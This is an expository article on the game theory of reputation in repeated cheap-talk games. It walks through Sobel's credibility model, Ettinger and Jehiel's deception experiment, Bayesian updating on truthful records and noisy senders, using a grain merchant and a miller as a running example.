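# Reputation for truthful announcements in repeated cheap-talk games

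## Costless announcements and why a record can make them believable

Game theorists study reputation for truthful announcements through repeated interactions between a sender, who knows something and announces it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver, who hears the announcement and acts. The announcement itself doesn't affect the sender's payoff, but the sender may benefit when the receiver is mistaken. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how such a sender becomes believable by providing accurate information, and when the sender benefits from exploiting the receiver's trust.

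A grain merchant sells to the same miller every week. Before each delivery, the merchant says whether the grain is dry or damp, and the miller finds out the truth when grinding it. Every report proves right for a year. The two then negotiate a contract worth more than many years of weekly deliveries. The merchant announces that giving way is impossible because a private agreement with a third party imposes a ruinous penalty on any sale below 300 a tonne. The miller cannot see the agreement before answering. Holding out for 280 would lose the contract if the agreement exists, but would probably bring the price down if it doesn't. The miller's only evidence is fifty-two accurate reports about moisture, and how much they should count depends on why the merchant made them.

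Both the weekly remarks and the final claim are cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the term for messages that are costless, non-binding and unverifiable, though they may still change what the listener believes. "Costless" means that the messages affect payoffs, the numbers that record how good each outcome is for each player, only through what the receiver does next.

### One announcement between opponents

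In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) used a laboratory game with just two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The sender sees the state and announces "0" or "1", and the receiver then picks a number *a* between 0 and 1. If the true state is *s*, the receiver earns 1 − (*a* − *s*)², so the receiver's best choice is the probability they assign to state 1. An opposed sender earns (*a* − *s*)², so one player's gain is the other's loss.

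Suppose they play a single round, and the receiver picks a higher number after hearing "1" than after hearing "0". The sender wants a low number in state 1 and a high number in state 0, so the sender always announces the wrong state. A receiver who understands this should instead pick the higher number after "0". But then the sender does best by telling the truth, which makes the reversed responses wrong too. In any equilibrium, therefore, the receiver picks the same number whatever the sender announces. If the two states are equally likely, that number is ½, and the receiver earns ¾ and the sender ¼.

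In what economists call a babbling equilibrium, the sender's words have no connection with the state and the receiver ignores them. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the receiver has nothing to learn from the words and the sender can't influence a receiver who ignores them. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that cheap talk always allows such an equilibrium, even between players whose interests coincide. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in that case, because people who share a language start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Between pure opponents, babbling is the only kind of equilibrium. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, notes in passing that babbling has one merit for receivers, who can't be deceived by messages they ignore.

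Announcements can convey nothing even under much milder conflict. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a firm must give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. The firm earns 1 if an able Sally gets the demanding job, 3 if a less able Sally gets the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. Sally prefers the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better. She will therefore claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing and, if both ability levels are equally likely, gives her the undemanding job. When Sally is able, both she and the firm would have done better had the firm believed her. Announcements are similarly uninformative whenever all senders want the same response, whatever they privately know. *Signaling Games* gives the general argument, and *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a version for rivals who try to reassure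 each other, in which costless reassurance conveys nothing because every kind of sender wants the other side to cooperate.

The merchant's last announcement has the same structure as Sally's. The merchant wants the miller to believe there is an agreement, whether or not the merchant is bound by one, so if the two are strangers who meet only once, the announcement should not influence the miller at all.

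*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the sender's and receiver's interests partly overlap, the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose the truth is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, each player's loss grows with the square of the distance between the receiver's action and that player's ideal action, and the sender always wants an action 0.1 higher than the receiver does. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender announces only whether the number is above or below 0.3, because a finer report would tempt the sender to exaggerate.

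### Two things repetition can do

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes two mechanisms that people conflate in ordinary speech. People may expect a partner to *do* something because the partner would otherwise be punished, or they may believe a partner to *be* something because of what the partner has done so far.

The receiver in a cheap-talk game punishes a lie by no longer listening. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, find this strategy in the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you": the sender tells the truth and the receiver acts on it until a lie is discovered, after which they babble forever, meaning that the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Whether this keeps a sender truthful depends on patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies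 a payoff for each period of waiting. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, 100 next week is worth 90 today, and 100 the week after is worth 81. Cabral gives the example of a seller who gets a price of 1 for goods that buyers can judge only after paying. If good quality costs 0.6 to produce, honest trade earns 0.4 in every period, while cheating earns 1 once and nothing afterwards. Honest trade is worth 0.4/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. This equals 1 when δ is 0.6, so sellers with a lower discount factor cheat.

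Babbling hurts both sides, so after a lie both have reason to talk their way back to cooperation. A sender who foresees this has less to fear from the threat of babbling, and Kivinen and Kuzmics make this weakness the centre of their paper. The threat also works only if the sender earns more from honest communication than from babbling. The opposed sender in the two-state game earns ¼ a round from a receiver who ignores every word, and nothing from telling the truth to a receiver who believes it. When the receiver stops listening, this sender loses only the chance of a profitable lie.

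Learning, by contrast, requires more than repetition. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, observe that in a standard repeated game the future looks the same after any history. A hundred honest rounds therefore give the receiver no more reason to expect honesty in the next round than in the first. The record becomes informative only if the receiver is unsure what type of player the sender is. In the simplest case, the sender is either an honest type, who always tells the truth, or a strategic type, who tells the truth or lies depending on which brings the greater benefit over the whole relationship. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small doubt of this sort to games where theory, contrary to common sense, had left no role for reputation. According to Mailath and Samuelson, even a slight chance that a player is a type committed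 to one course of action can change the outcome dramatically if that player is patient enough. Types may also differ in more than honesty, and *The Confidence Game* (2026), which applies these models to language models that advise people, describes the sender by both honesty and ability.

The miller cannot tell from fifty-two truthful reports whether the merchant is simply honest or was truthful only for fear that the miller would stop listening. An honest merchant should also be truthful about a contract worth far more than a weekly delivery. A merchant motivated only by that fear might lie about the contract, because the year's record shows only that lying was not worthwhile at the weekly stakes.

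### Updating on a clean record

A sender's reputation is the probability that the receiver gives to the honest type. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the receiver how to move it. Let *r* be the reputation at the start and *q* the rate at which strategic senders lie. An honest sender produces *n* true statements in a row with certainty, and a strategic one does so with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After a clean record of length *n* the reputation is

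*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

A single lie takes it to zero, because the honest type never tells one. (If honest senders sometimes make mistakes, their own error rate enters the formula too and the fall is gentler.)

Suppose the receiver thinks a sender is honest with probability 0.2 and believes that dishonest senders lie half the time. The sender's reputation, or the receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender is honest, rises to 1/3 after one true statement, 1/2 after two and 2/3 after three. After four it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16), or 0.8. The receiver should then expect the fifth statement to be true with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.9, because even a dishonest sender tells the truth half the time.

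These numbers come from Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, in which a fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth. In the baseline version, receivers heard only that the human senders lied half the time on average. The game ran for twenty rounds, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

The calculation assumes that dishonest senders lie at a constant rate. Ettinger and Jehiel call this inference naive, and a strategic sender has an incentive to exploit it. Suppose all dishonest senders tell the truth four times and lie in the fifth round, a plan that Ettinger and Jehiel call the deceptive tactic. Honest and dishonest senders then have identical records through round four, so the four true statements carry no information about which type the sender is. The reputation should stay at 0.2, and the decisive fifth announcement is true with probability 0.2,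 not the 0.9 that the naive receiver calculated. The receiver may even be right about the average rate of lying, since a sender who lies in round five and in nine of the remaining fifteen rounds lies in exactly half of the twenty.

Yet senders could not all behave this way if receivers understood it, because receivers would then bet against the fifth announcement. To find behaviour that remains optimal when everyone understands it, theorists use sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced in *Sequential Equilibria*. It specifies what each player does and believes at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches, and requires each decision to be the best one for the rest of the game given those beliefs. At the points that play does reach, beliefs come from Bayes' rule and the players' strategies, as Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency,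 Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. The lying rate in the formula must therefore be the one that strategic senders would choose, knowing how the receiver will respond.

Ettinger and Jehiel's game has exactly one such equilibrium. A strategic sender with a clean record lies with probability 0.48 in the first round, 0.46 in the second, 0.39 in the third, 0.20 in the fourth and 1 in the fifth, which is the decisive round. Four true statements raise the sender's reputation from 0.2 to about 0.65. Because only honest senders tell the truth in the decisive round, 0.65 is also the probability that the fifth announcement is true after four true ones. This is well above 0.2 but well below 0.9. It also depends on the receiver knowing the sender's payoffs and the share of honest senders, and the miller doesn't know either of these.

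### Reports, plans and claims to be bound

The moisture figures describe grain that was dry or damp before the merchant spoke. The miller later learns which it was and can check each report against the facts. The formula above takes the record of these checked reports as its input.

The merchant's statement "I will deliver on Friday" announces an intended action, so there is no outside fact for it to match. Farrell and Rabin ask whether the speaker would want to carry out such an announcement if the listener believed it, and whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. Two friends choosing a restaurant pass both tests, because each wants to be where the other is. Two hunters may pass only the first. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they split, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who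 says "I will hunt stag" and is sure the other believes it does best by keeping the promise. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits would say the same, because he gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the announcement is worthless here. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies repeated announcements of this kind, in which a patient player tells a series of opponents what it intends to do and builds a reputation for keeping its word.

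A binding claim goes further, because the sender says that it no longer has a choice. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of this old tactic. In its example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price paid is more than $16,000. At $16,500 the house would cost the buyer $21,500, so the buyer would walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000. Schelling insists that the seller must be able to see the commitment, because a hidden bet gains the buyer nothing. By the same logic, an imaginary bet works as well as a real one if the seller takes the buyer's word for it.

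The merchant's agreement is of the invisible kind. A miller who gives in and pays 300 may never find out whether it existed. The miller could test the claim only by refusing, at the risk of losing the contract. The claim therefore differs from the fifty-two earlier reports, even though the agreement's existence, like the grain's moisture, is settled before the merchant mentions it.

According to Schelling, a loud declaration can itself commit a bargainer if backing down would visibly ruin the bargainer's reputation and the other side knows it. The merchant's clean record over the past year would then serve as a deposit, which the merchant would lose by announcing a floor of 300 and selling at 280. But the merchant's reputation with the miller is worth at most the future trade it protects, and the contract under negotiation is worth more than many years of that trade.

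## Theory: Sobel's model of how credibility is built and spent

A reputation that protects future trade gives a sender a reason to tell the truth today, but it also lets the sender exploit the receiver's trust when a lie would earn more than that trade. Sobel's model includes both incentives. In it, a receiver depends on a sender who may be a friend, with the same interests as the receiver, or an enemy, who has opposite interests and gains from every mistake the receiver makes. An enemy would also claim to be a friend, so the receiver has to judge the sender by conduct.

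The sender and receiver interact over a series of periods. In each period, the sender learns a fact and makes a true or false announcement about it, and the receiver then acts. Afterward the receiver learns the fact too, and so can check each announcement before hearing the next. The stakes vary from period to period, as they would for an informant who reports on a patrol one week and an offensive the next.

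The friend always tells the truth. The enemy gains immediately from a lie, in proportion to the stake and the receiver's trust, but the lie exposes the liar. The enemy gains little or nothing in the current period from telling the truth, because the receiver acts on good information, but the receiver becomes more willing to believe the next announcement. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the enemy's truths as investments in a reputation and the enemy's lies as ways of exploiting it. The enemy therefore has reason to act like a friend while the stakes are low. In *Reputation Pays* (1987), an early account of the model for political scientists, Salonen and Wiberg say that partnerships last until someone cashes in.

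The model also offers one answer to a puzzle that Crawford (2019) raises in *Deceived while Rational*, which is why an enemy's cheap talk would ever fool anyone. If the receiver knows that the sender is an enemy, the sender's words have no effect in equilibrium. In Sobel's model, the receiver doesn't know this and listens because the sender may be a friend, which allows an enemy's lie to succeed.

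### Two periods, solved backwards

Two periods are enough to show when the enemy tells the truth to build credibility and when it lies to exploit that credibility. The following version adapts Sobel's model to the payoffs of Ettinger and Jehiel's two-state game, so the numbers are not Sobel's. The receiver again picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses its squared distance from the true state, and the enemy gains what the receiver loses. The first period has a stake of 1 and the second, decisive period has a stake of *w*, which multiplies both players' payoffs. At the start, the receiver assigns probability α to the sender being honest.

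The receiver's best choice therefore differs from the announced number by the probability that the announcement is false. A receiver who hears "1" and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is false chooses 0.7. The receiver then loses 0.3² = 0.09 if the announcement is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false.

In the decisive period, a sender with a clean record has reputation *r*. An enemy has no future periods in which reputation matters, so it wants only to make the receiver's error larger. If *r* is above ½, the enemy always lies. The receiver expects this, but the announcement is still more likely to be true than false, so the receiver chooses an action closer to the announced state and the enemy earns *wr*².

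If *r* is below ½, an enemy who always lied would make the announcement false more often than true. The receiver would bet against it, and the enemy would then prefer to tell the truth. The enemy can do no better than lie just often enough to make the announcement true half the time. The receiver then picks ½, and the enemy earns *w*/4. An enemy already caught lying also earns *w*/4, because the receiver ignores that sender and picks ½. A reputation below ½ is therefore worth nothing extra to the enemy.

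Now take the first period, and let *d* be the probability that the first message is false. Only enemies lie, so *d* is 1 − α multiplied by the enemy's own probability of lying. By Bayes' rule, a true first message raises the sender's reputation to

*r* = α/(1 − *d*).

An enemy who lies immediately earns (1 − *d*)² in the first period and *w*/4 in the second. An enemy who waits earns *d*² in the first period and *wr*² in the second. The enemy will mix lies and truths only if the two plans pay the same:

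(1 − *d*)² + *w*/4 = *d*² + *wr*².

Since (1 − *d*)² − *d*² equals 1 − 2*d*, this simplifies to

1 − 2*d* = *w*(*r*² − ¼).

The left side is the enemy's gain from lying in the first period, and the right side is the gain from having a clean record in the decisive period. The condition holds when *r* exceeds ½ and *d* is positive. As *d* rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so they are equal for at most one value of *d*. If the right side is larger when *d* is zero, the enemy always gains more by waiting and never lies early.

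### What a larger stake does to the record

If a receiver starts at α = 0.4 and the decisive period is worth five times the first, the condition holds at *d* ≈ 0.303. Enemies make up 0.6 of senders, so each enemy lies early with probability 0.303/0.6 ≈ 0.50. A true first message raises the sender's reputation to 0.4/0.697 ≈ 0.57. As a check, the immediate lie (0.697² + 1.25) and the delayed one (0.303² + 5 × 0.574²) both earn about 1.74.

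If the decisive stake rises to 20, *d* falls to about 0.239. The enemy then lies early with probability 0.40, and a true message raises the reputation only to 0.53.

With α = 0.6 and a second-period stake of 20, the enemy never lies in the first period. Waiting earns the enemy nothing in the first period, when the receiver believes every word, and 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 in the second. Lying at once earns 1 in the first period and 5 in the second, a total of 6. Since friends and enemies both tell the truth in the first period, the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type, and the reputation stays at 0.6.

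The table repeats the calculation for other stakes. In every row the enemy is certain to lie in the decisive period, so the last column also gives the probability that the decisive message is true, given that the first message was true.

| Starting probability of honesty (α) | Decisive stake (*w*) | Probability that an enemy lies early | Reputation after a true first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
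| 0.4 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0 | 0.60 |

A clean record is weaker evidence of friendship when the decisive period after it matters more. A true message is evidence that the sender is a friend only to the extent that an enemy might have lied, and a larger stake gives enemies more reason to tell the truth until the decisive period. For a receiver who starts at 0.4, the sender's reputation after a true message falls towards ½ as the stake grows. It can't fall below ½, because a reputation that low would be worthless to the enemy, who would go back to lying early. For a receiver whose initial belief α is above ½, the record becomes completely uninformative once the stake *w* reaches 1/(α² − ¼). That cutoff is about 9 when α is 0.6 and about 2.6 when α is 0.8, so an already trusted sender's record becomes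 uninformative at quite modest stakes.

The receiver still benefits from the enemy's patience, though mostly in the early period. Morris distinguishes a *discipline effect*, in which concern for reputation makes a bad advisor give better advice now, from a *sorting effect*, in which the receiver learns whom to trust later. At α = 0.4, raising the decisive stake strengthens the discipline effect and nearly eliminates the sorting effect. A receiver who could not use the record would ignore both messages and expect to lose 0.25 in the first period. The enemy's caution cuts this loss to 0.21 when the decisive stake is 5 and to 0.18 when it is 20. In the decisive period, the record cuts the expected loss from 1.25 to 1.23 at the lower stake and from 5.00 to 4.99 at the higher one.

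Longer records follow the same pattern. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, the lying rates given earlier imply that about 14 per cent of strategic senders use the deceptive tactic. When the decisive round is worth ten ordinary rounds instead of five, they put the figure at about 18 per cent. The reputation of a sender who has told four truths is then about 0.58, down from 0.65. Human senders in their experiment used the tactic roughly a quarter of the time.

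Even a very large prize can't lead all strategic senders to use the tactic. If they all did and the decisive round were worth five, each would earn 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, over the first five rounds. A sender who instead lied in round one would earn 1 from a fully trusting receiver and then a quarter of each remaining stake, for a total of 3. More generally, Ettinger and Jehiel show that deceivers can never outnumber honest senders among those who reach the decisive round with a clean record.

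### Fifty-two accurate reports

The grain merchant's year of weekly reports fits this framework if the miller treats the merchant as either a friend or an enemy and the contract as a decisive fifty-third period. Suppose the miller initially puts the probability of a friend at 0.6, and every enemy would report moisture truthfully for fifty-two weeks and then lie about the contract. This enemy earns nothing in the weekly periods and 0.36 of the contract's stake in the last. The most profitable alternative is to lie in the first week, which earns 1 from a trusting miller and then a quarter of the fifty-one remaining weekly stakes and of the contract. Waiting to lie earns more once the contract is worth over 125 weekly deliveries, or about two and a half years of trade. Above that value, fifty-two accurate reports leave the miller's belief at 0.6, because friends and enemies both report truthfully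 until the contract.

A miller who starts lower learns something, but only up to a ceiling. The record can change the miller's belief only if enemies were willing to lie in at least one of those weeks. An early lie could add at most 1 + 51/4, or 13.75, compared with waiting, so the value of the clean record, *w*(*r*² − ¼), can't exceed 13.75. If the contract is worth four years of weekly deliveries, *w* is 208 and *r* can't rise above 0.56. A miller who began at 0.3 or 0.5 ends no higher than 0.56, and one who began above 0.56 ends where they started. The naive calculation assumes that enemies lie half the time whatever the stake. Under that assumption, fifty-two truths would leave practically no doubt about the merchant's honesty, even for a miller who started at 0.2.

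These payoffs assume that an enemy gives something up with every truthful weekly report. A real merchant may profit from honest weekly trade and would then have less reason to lie early, so a year of accurate reports would be even weaker evidence that the merchant is not an enemy.

A truthful record is better evidence, though, if the sender built it before anyone could foresee the decisive period. Suppose a sender's reputation starts at 0.4 and everyone expects two periods, each with a stake of 1. An enemy then lies in the first period with probability 0.67. If the second period unexpectedly has a stake of 20, a sender who told the truth in the first enters it with a reputation of 0.67. If everyone had foreseen the stake of 20, that reputation would have been only 0.53.

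### A sender the receiver already distrusts

The indifference condition above holds only if *r* exceeds ½, which is impossible in the two-period game when α is below ¼. Enemies lie early as often as they can without making the receiver act against the message, so the first message is false exactly half the time. A true message then doubles the sender's reputation from α to 2α, which is still below ½. The clean record gains the enemy nothing in the decisive period, so lying early neither helps nor hurts the enemy.

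Suppose α = 0.2. An enemy lies in the first period with probability 0.625, so the message is false with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the message proves true, the sender's reputation rises to 0.4. In the decisive period an enemy lies with probability 0.83, and the message is again false half the time. In both periods the receiver is indifferent between believing and disbelieving the message, chooses ½, and does no better than without the messages. These results are the same for any value of *w*.

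So a sender's reputation can double without the next announcement becoming any more credible. The sender is now twice as likely to be a friend, but an enemy who survives the first period lies more often in the second, and the two changes cancel.

A longer record can overcome this distrust, even when the receiver initially thinks the sender is almost certainly hostile. Each truth in a run of coin-toss announcements doubles the sender's reputation, so with five periods, a sender who starts above 1/32 can reach the decisive period with some credibility. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers, who also give the sender a starting reputation of 0.2, therefore have reason to listen after four truths. With ten periods, the threshold drops to 1/1024. However, a large decisive stake still keeps the final reputation close to one half.

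### Long dealings without a contract

Sobel argues that reputation can justify long-term arrangements that no binding contract supports. Morris notes that a receiver who could contract to pay the sender for accuracy, or commit in advance to a rule for responding to advice, would generally do so. Sobel's model applies where neither is possible. The enemy tells the truth because the same receiver may come back with a more important question, which can happen only if the relationship continues.

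Suppose α is 0.6 and *w* is 20 in the two-period game. If the receiver consults a new sender in each period, an enemy has no reputation to protect, so each message is true with a probability of only 0.6. The expected loss is 0.24 in the first period, where the stake is 1, and 4.80 in the second, where the stake is 20, for a total of 5.04. A receiver who keeps the same sender expects to lose nothing in the first period and 4.80 in the second. The saving of 0.24 comes entirely from the first period, because the sender is no more trustworthy in the second period than a new one would be.

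The average combines very different results with friends and with enemies. At α = 0.4 and *w* = 5, a receiver who ignores every message loses 1.50. One who listens loses about 1.00 if the sender is a friend and 1.74 if the sender is an enemy, for an expected loss of 1.44, so the receiver is right to listen. A receiver who faces an enemy would have done better to ignore every message, but can't tell that the sender is an enemy until the decisive lie.

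In this game the enemy's gain is the receiver's loss, so they can't both benefit from the relationship. Both sides can benefit when the sender earns trust by performing useful services, a case Sobel's argument also covers. Salonen and Wiberg give an example, adapted from Kreps and Wilson's work, in which a board fills a post for one period at a time. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if they follow the policy the board wants and 0 otherwise. The board believes there is a 1/3 probability that the abler candidate prefers its policy. A candidate who prefers the other policy gets 3 in the post by following it and 2 by following the board's. Outside the post, that candidate gets 1 from their preferred policy and 0 from the board's.

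For a single period, the board should choose the safe candidate, because it puts the probability that the abler candidate shares its preferences at 1/3, below the 1/2 at which it would be willing to hire either. Over five periods, there is an equilibrium in which the board hires the abler candidate for the first four. This candidate follows the board's policy in the first three periods whatever their own preference, so the board's belief stays at 1/3. In the fourth, a candidate who disagrees with the board follows their own policy with probability 1/2. If the candidate follows the board's policy again, the belief rises to 1/2, and the board is willing to hire either candidate in the last period. A candidate who disagrees and is hired again then follows their own policy.

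With Salonen and Wiberg's payoffs, the board expects about 4.17 over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. A candidate who disagrees with the board expects 10, compared with 5 if the board knew of the disagreement from the start. Both therefore benefit from the board's uncertainty. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that an attractive post can keep a capable opponent well behaved for a very long time without changing the opponent's views. The board gets four periods of mostly good service this way but learns little from them about what the candidate will do in the fifth.

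The stake is constant in the board's example, but a lender can let it grow. Sobel's paper includes a model of loans, and *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) lists it among the models in which the stakes in a relationship start small and increase gradually.

### Why one lie is enough

Once a detected lie reduces the sender's reputation to zero, later truths can't restore it, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The receiver then knows the sender is an opponent, and they return to babbling. In Ettinger and Jehiel's equilibrium, an exposed sender tells the truth half the time and the receiver picks ½ in every remaining round.

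After this breakdown, Sobel's receiver ignores the enemy because the messages have become worthless. This takes no resolve, unlike a threat that the receiver might regret carrying out. A pure opponent also has no offer to make that would benefit both sides, whereas both sides have reason to lift the punishment that Kivinen and Kuzmics study.

A detected lie destroys the sender's reputation only if friends never lie. Ettinger and Jehiel guarantee this by using machines as the honest senders. Sobel assumes it, but Morris points out that the equilibrium would survive if friends could choose. When the enemy wants the receiver to be wrong in every state, telling the truth never makes a sender look like an enemy, so a friend has no reason to lie. If friends occasionally lied for reasons of their own, such as tact or secrecy, a detected lie would lower the reputation without destroying it.

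The assumption matters most when the equilibrium contains no early lies. With α = 0.6 and *w* = 20, neither type lies in the first period. If a lie occurs anyway, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the receiver should believe, because the lie had probability zero. Salonen and Wiberg have the same problem in their example, and they assume that any departure from good behaviour comes from the candidate who disagrees with the board. They concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, but defend it on the ground that the other type has no motive to depart. With honest machines the problem doesn't arise, since a machine that can only tell the truth can't have lied. The enemy's early truthfulness depends on the receiver attributing any lie to the enemy, because a receiver who might attribute a first lie to a friend would give the enemy more reason to try one.

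The sender must also know the facts, and the receiver must later learn them exactly. Otherwise a false announcement may be an honest mistake, and a liar can deceive the receiver repeatedly without complete exposure, as *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) shows by adding noise to the sender's information. In Morris's model, the bad advisor always favours one particular decision. If the advisor's information is perfect and the later decision matters enough to the advisor, even the bad advisor tells the truth in one equilibrium, because the decision maker treats any false message as proof of bad intent.

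A sender's type must also stay the same. If a ministry changes its leadership or a firm changes its owners, old lies and old truths may be weak evidence about the present sender. If there were some chance of such a change in every period, an exposed liar's reputation would begin to recover without any new evidence.

Finally, an exposed sender loses all of the receiver's trust only if their interests are wholly opposed. If their interests partly coincide, a receiver who knows the sender's bias can still learn something from a vague report, such as an announcement in Crawford and Sobel's game that a number lies above or below 0.3. The exposed sender then loses only the additional trust that a friend would have enjoyed.

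## Theory: lies that pass for mistakes, and honest advisors who shade their advice

In Sobel's model, the receiver can treat one false statement as proof of hostility, because friends always know the truth and always tell it. Most real senders make mistakes, as when an informant misreads a troop movement or a merchant's moisture meter drifts, so a liar whose statement proves false can claim that it was a mistake.

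*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) describes the model in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*. The sender is a financial journalist who receives imperfect information about a traded asset each period and is either compulsively honest or out for profit. Whether the news is good or bad, a profit-seeking journalist gains in the short run by giving the opposite impression and trading on the market's mistake.

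### What one wrong statement costs

Suppose honest senders are wrong 20 per cent of the time because their information is wrong. Strategic senders have equally good information but reverse half of their reports, so they are wrong 50 per cent of the time. A sender with a reputation of 0.8 makes a statement that proves false. Out of 100 such senders, 80 are honest, of whom 16 would be wrong, and 20 are strategic, of whom 10 would be wrong. The sender's reputation therefore falls to 16/26, or about 0.62. If honest senders never erred, it would fall to zero, as it does in Sobel's model.

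A second false statement lowers the reputation to 0.39 and a third to 0.20. Each false statement multiplies the odds that the sender is honest by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and each true one multiplies them by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so two true statements slightly more than offset one false one. Even if strategic senders lied every time, a single false statement would only cut the reputation from 0.8 to 0.5.

A false statement damages the sender's reputation more when the receiver thinks honest senders rarely err. If the receiver put their error rate at 5 per cent instead of 20, the same false statement would lower the reputation from 0.8 to 0.29, and at 1 per cent the reputation would fall to 0.07. A strategic sender therefore gains by making the subject look harder than it is.

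The miller can estimate from the merchant's record how hard it is to judge the grain's moisture. A merchant who judged moisture correctly only 80 per cent of the time would have less than one chance in 100,000 of getting fifty-two reports right, so the grain must be easy to judge. The merchant also could not claim to be honestly mistaken about having signed a private agreement.

### Why a strategic sender keeps lying

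Noise also changes how often a strategic sender lies. Take the two-period game from the previous section, in which an enemy gains whatever the receiver loses, and suppose that every sender's information is right with probability 0.8. The numbers below come from this adapted game, not from Bénabou and Laroque. If enemies never lied in the first period, they would be wrong as often as friends. A false statement would then not damage a sender's reputation, so nothing would deter an enemy from lying. Enemies must therefore lie at least occasionally in the first period, however large the decisive stake.

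With a starting reputation of 0.6 and a decisive stake of 20, a perfectly informed enemy never lies early, but an imperfectly informed one does so about 8 per cent of the time. At that rate, a true first statement raises its reputation to 0.615 and a false one lowers it to 0.547. In the decisive period, an enemy with reputation *r* above ½ earns 0.16 + 0.36*r*² per unit of stake, so the higher reputation earns it 20 × 0.028, or about 0.56, more. Lying early raises the chance of a false statement from 0.2 to 0.8, so it lowers the enemy's expected later payoff by 0.6 × 0.56, or 0.34. The immediate gain from a lie is also 0.34, so the enemy is indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

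At smaller stakes, noise makes the enemy lie much more. It raises the probability of an early lie from 0.19 to 0.42 when the decisive stake is 5, and from 0.70 to 0.92 when it is 1. Reputation deters lying less because the receiver can no longer be sure who lied.

This is how an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", as Bénabou and Laroque put it. They conclude that where truthfulness is hard to verify, the market may need restrictions on trading by insiders. These restrictions reduce the sender's profit from a lie, so they don't depend on anyone detecting it.

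A high reputation can make lying more likely. Mathevet and colleagues study a sender who always wants the same response, such as a health agency that wants the public to take precautions whether or not the risk of infection is high. In their model, even the dependable type of agency raises a false alarm in a fixed share of low-risk periods, so a false alarm never proves that the agency is strategic. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, a strategic agency raises false alarms more often than the dependable type does. In their computations, it usually raises them more often as its reputation improves. Once its reputation is extremely high, it raises a false alarm in every low-risk period. The public still follows the warnings because a warning from such a trusted agency is likely enough to be true.

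Morris finds in an example that a biased advisor lies most of the time when their reputation is very low or very high, because a single report will hardly change it. The advisor tries to build a good reputation mainly in between, when the receiver is still unsure about them.

### Eventual exposure

When a sender keeps lying, statistical evidence accumulates even if no single lie is conclusive. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under fairly general conditions this evidence eventually destroys the sender's reputation. If the long-lived player is strategic, the probability that others assign to the committed type, who always behaves in one fixed way, tends to zero.

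To see why, suppose the receivers' belief settled somewhere between zero and one. New evidence would then no longer move it, which can happen only if strategic and honest senders make true and false statements at the same rates. The strategic sender would therefore be behaving honestly, and receivers would trust it fully. But if new evidence hardly moves the belief, one lie would do almost no harm to the sender's reputation, so the strategic sender would start lying again and the belief could not stay settled.

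The theorem requires the sender's type to stay fixed. The public evidence must be noisy enough that any observation could follow any action, yet informative enough for receivers to identify a fixed pattern of behaviour from long-run frequencies. Receivers must have a single best response to the honest type, and a strategic sender must be able to gain by departing from honesty when receivers respond that way. In the main version each receiver also plays only once, though Cripps and colleagues give further conditions under which the result holds for one long-lived receiver.

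Perfect monitoring can reverse this conclusion. If receivers detect any lie and then stop trusting the sender, a strategic sender may stay truthful and keep a reputation for honesty forever. A reputation can also last if the sender's type sometimes changes, because receivers then remain uncertain about it. Cripps and colleagues think models of long-run reputation should include some mechanism like this that renews uncertainty.

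Their result is consistent with Bénabou and Laroque's phrase about never being fully found out. The reputation approaches zero without reaching it, since any finite run of errors could have come from an honest sender. The theorem also gives no date by which the sender will be exposed, and a patient sender may profit from the reputation for a very long time before then.

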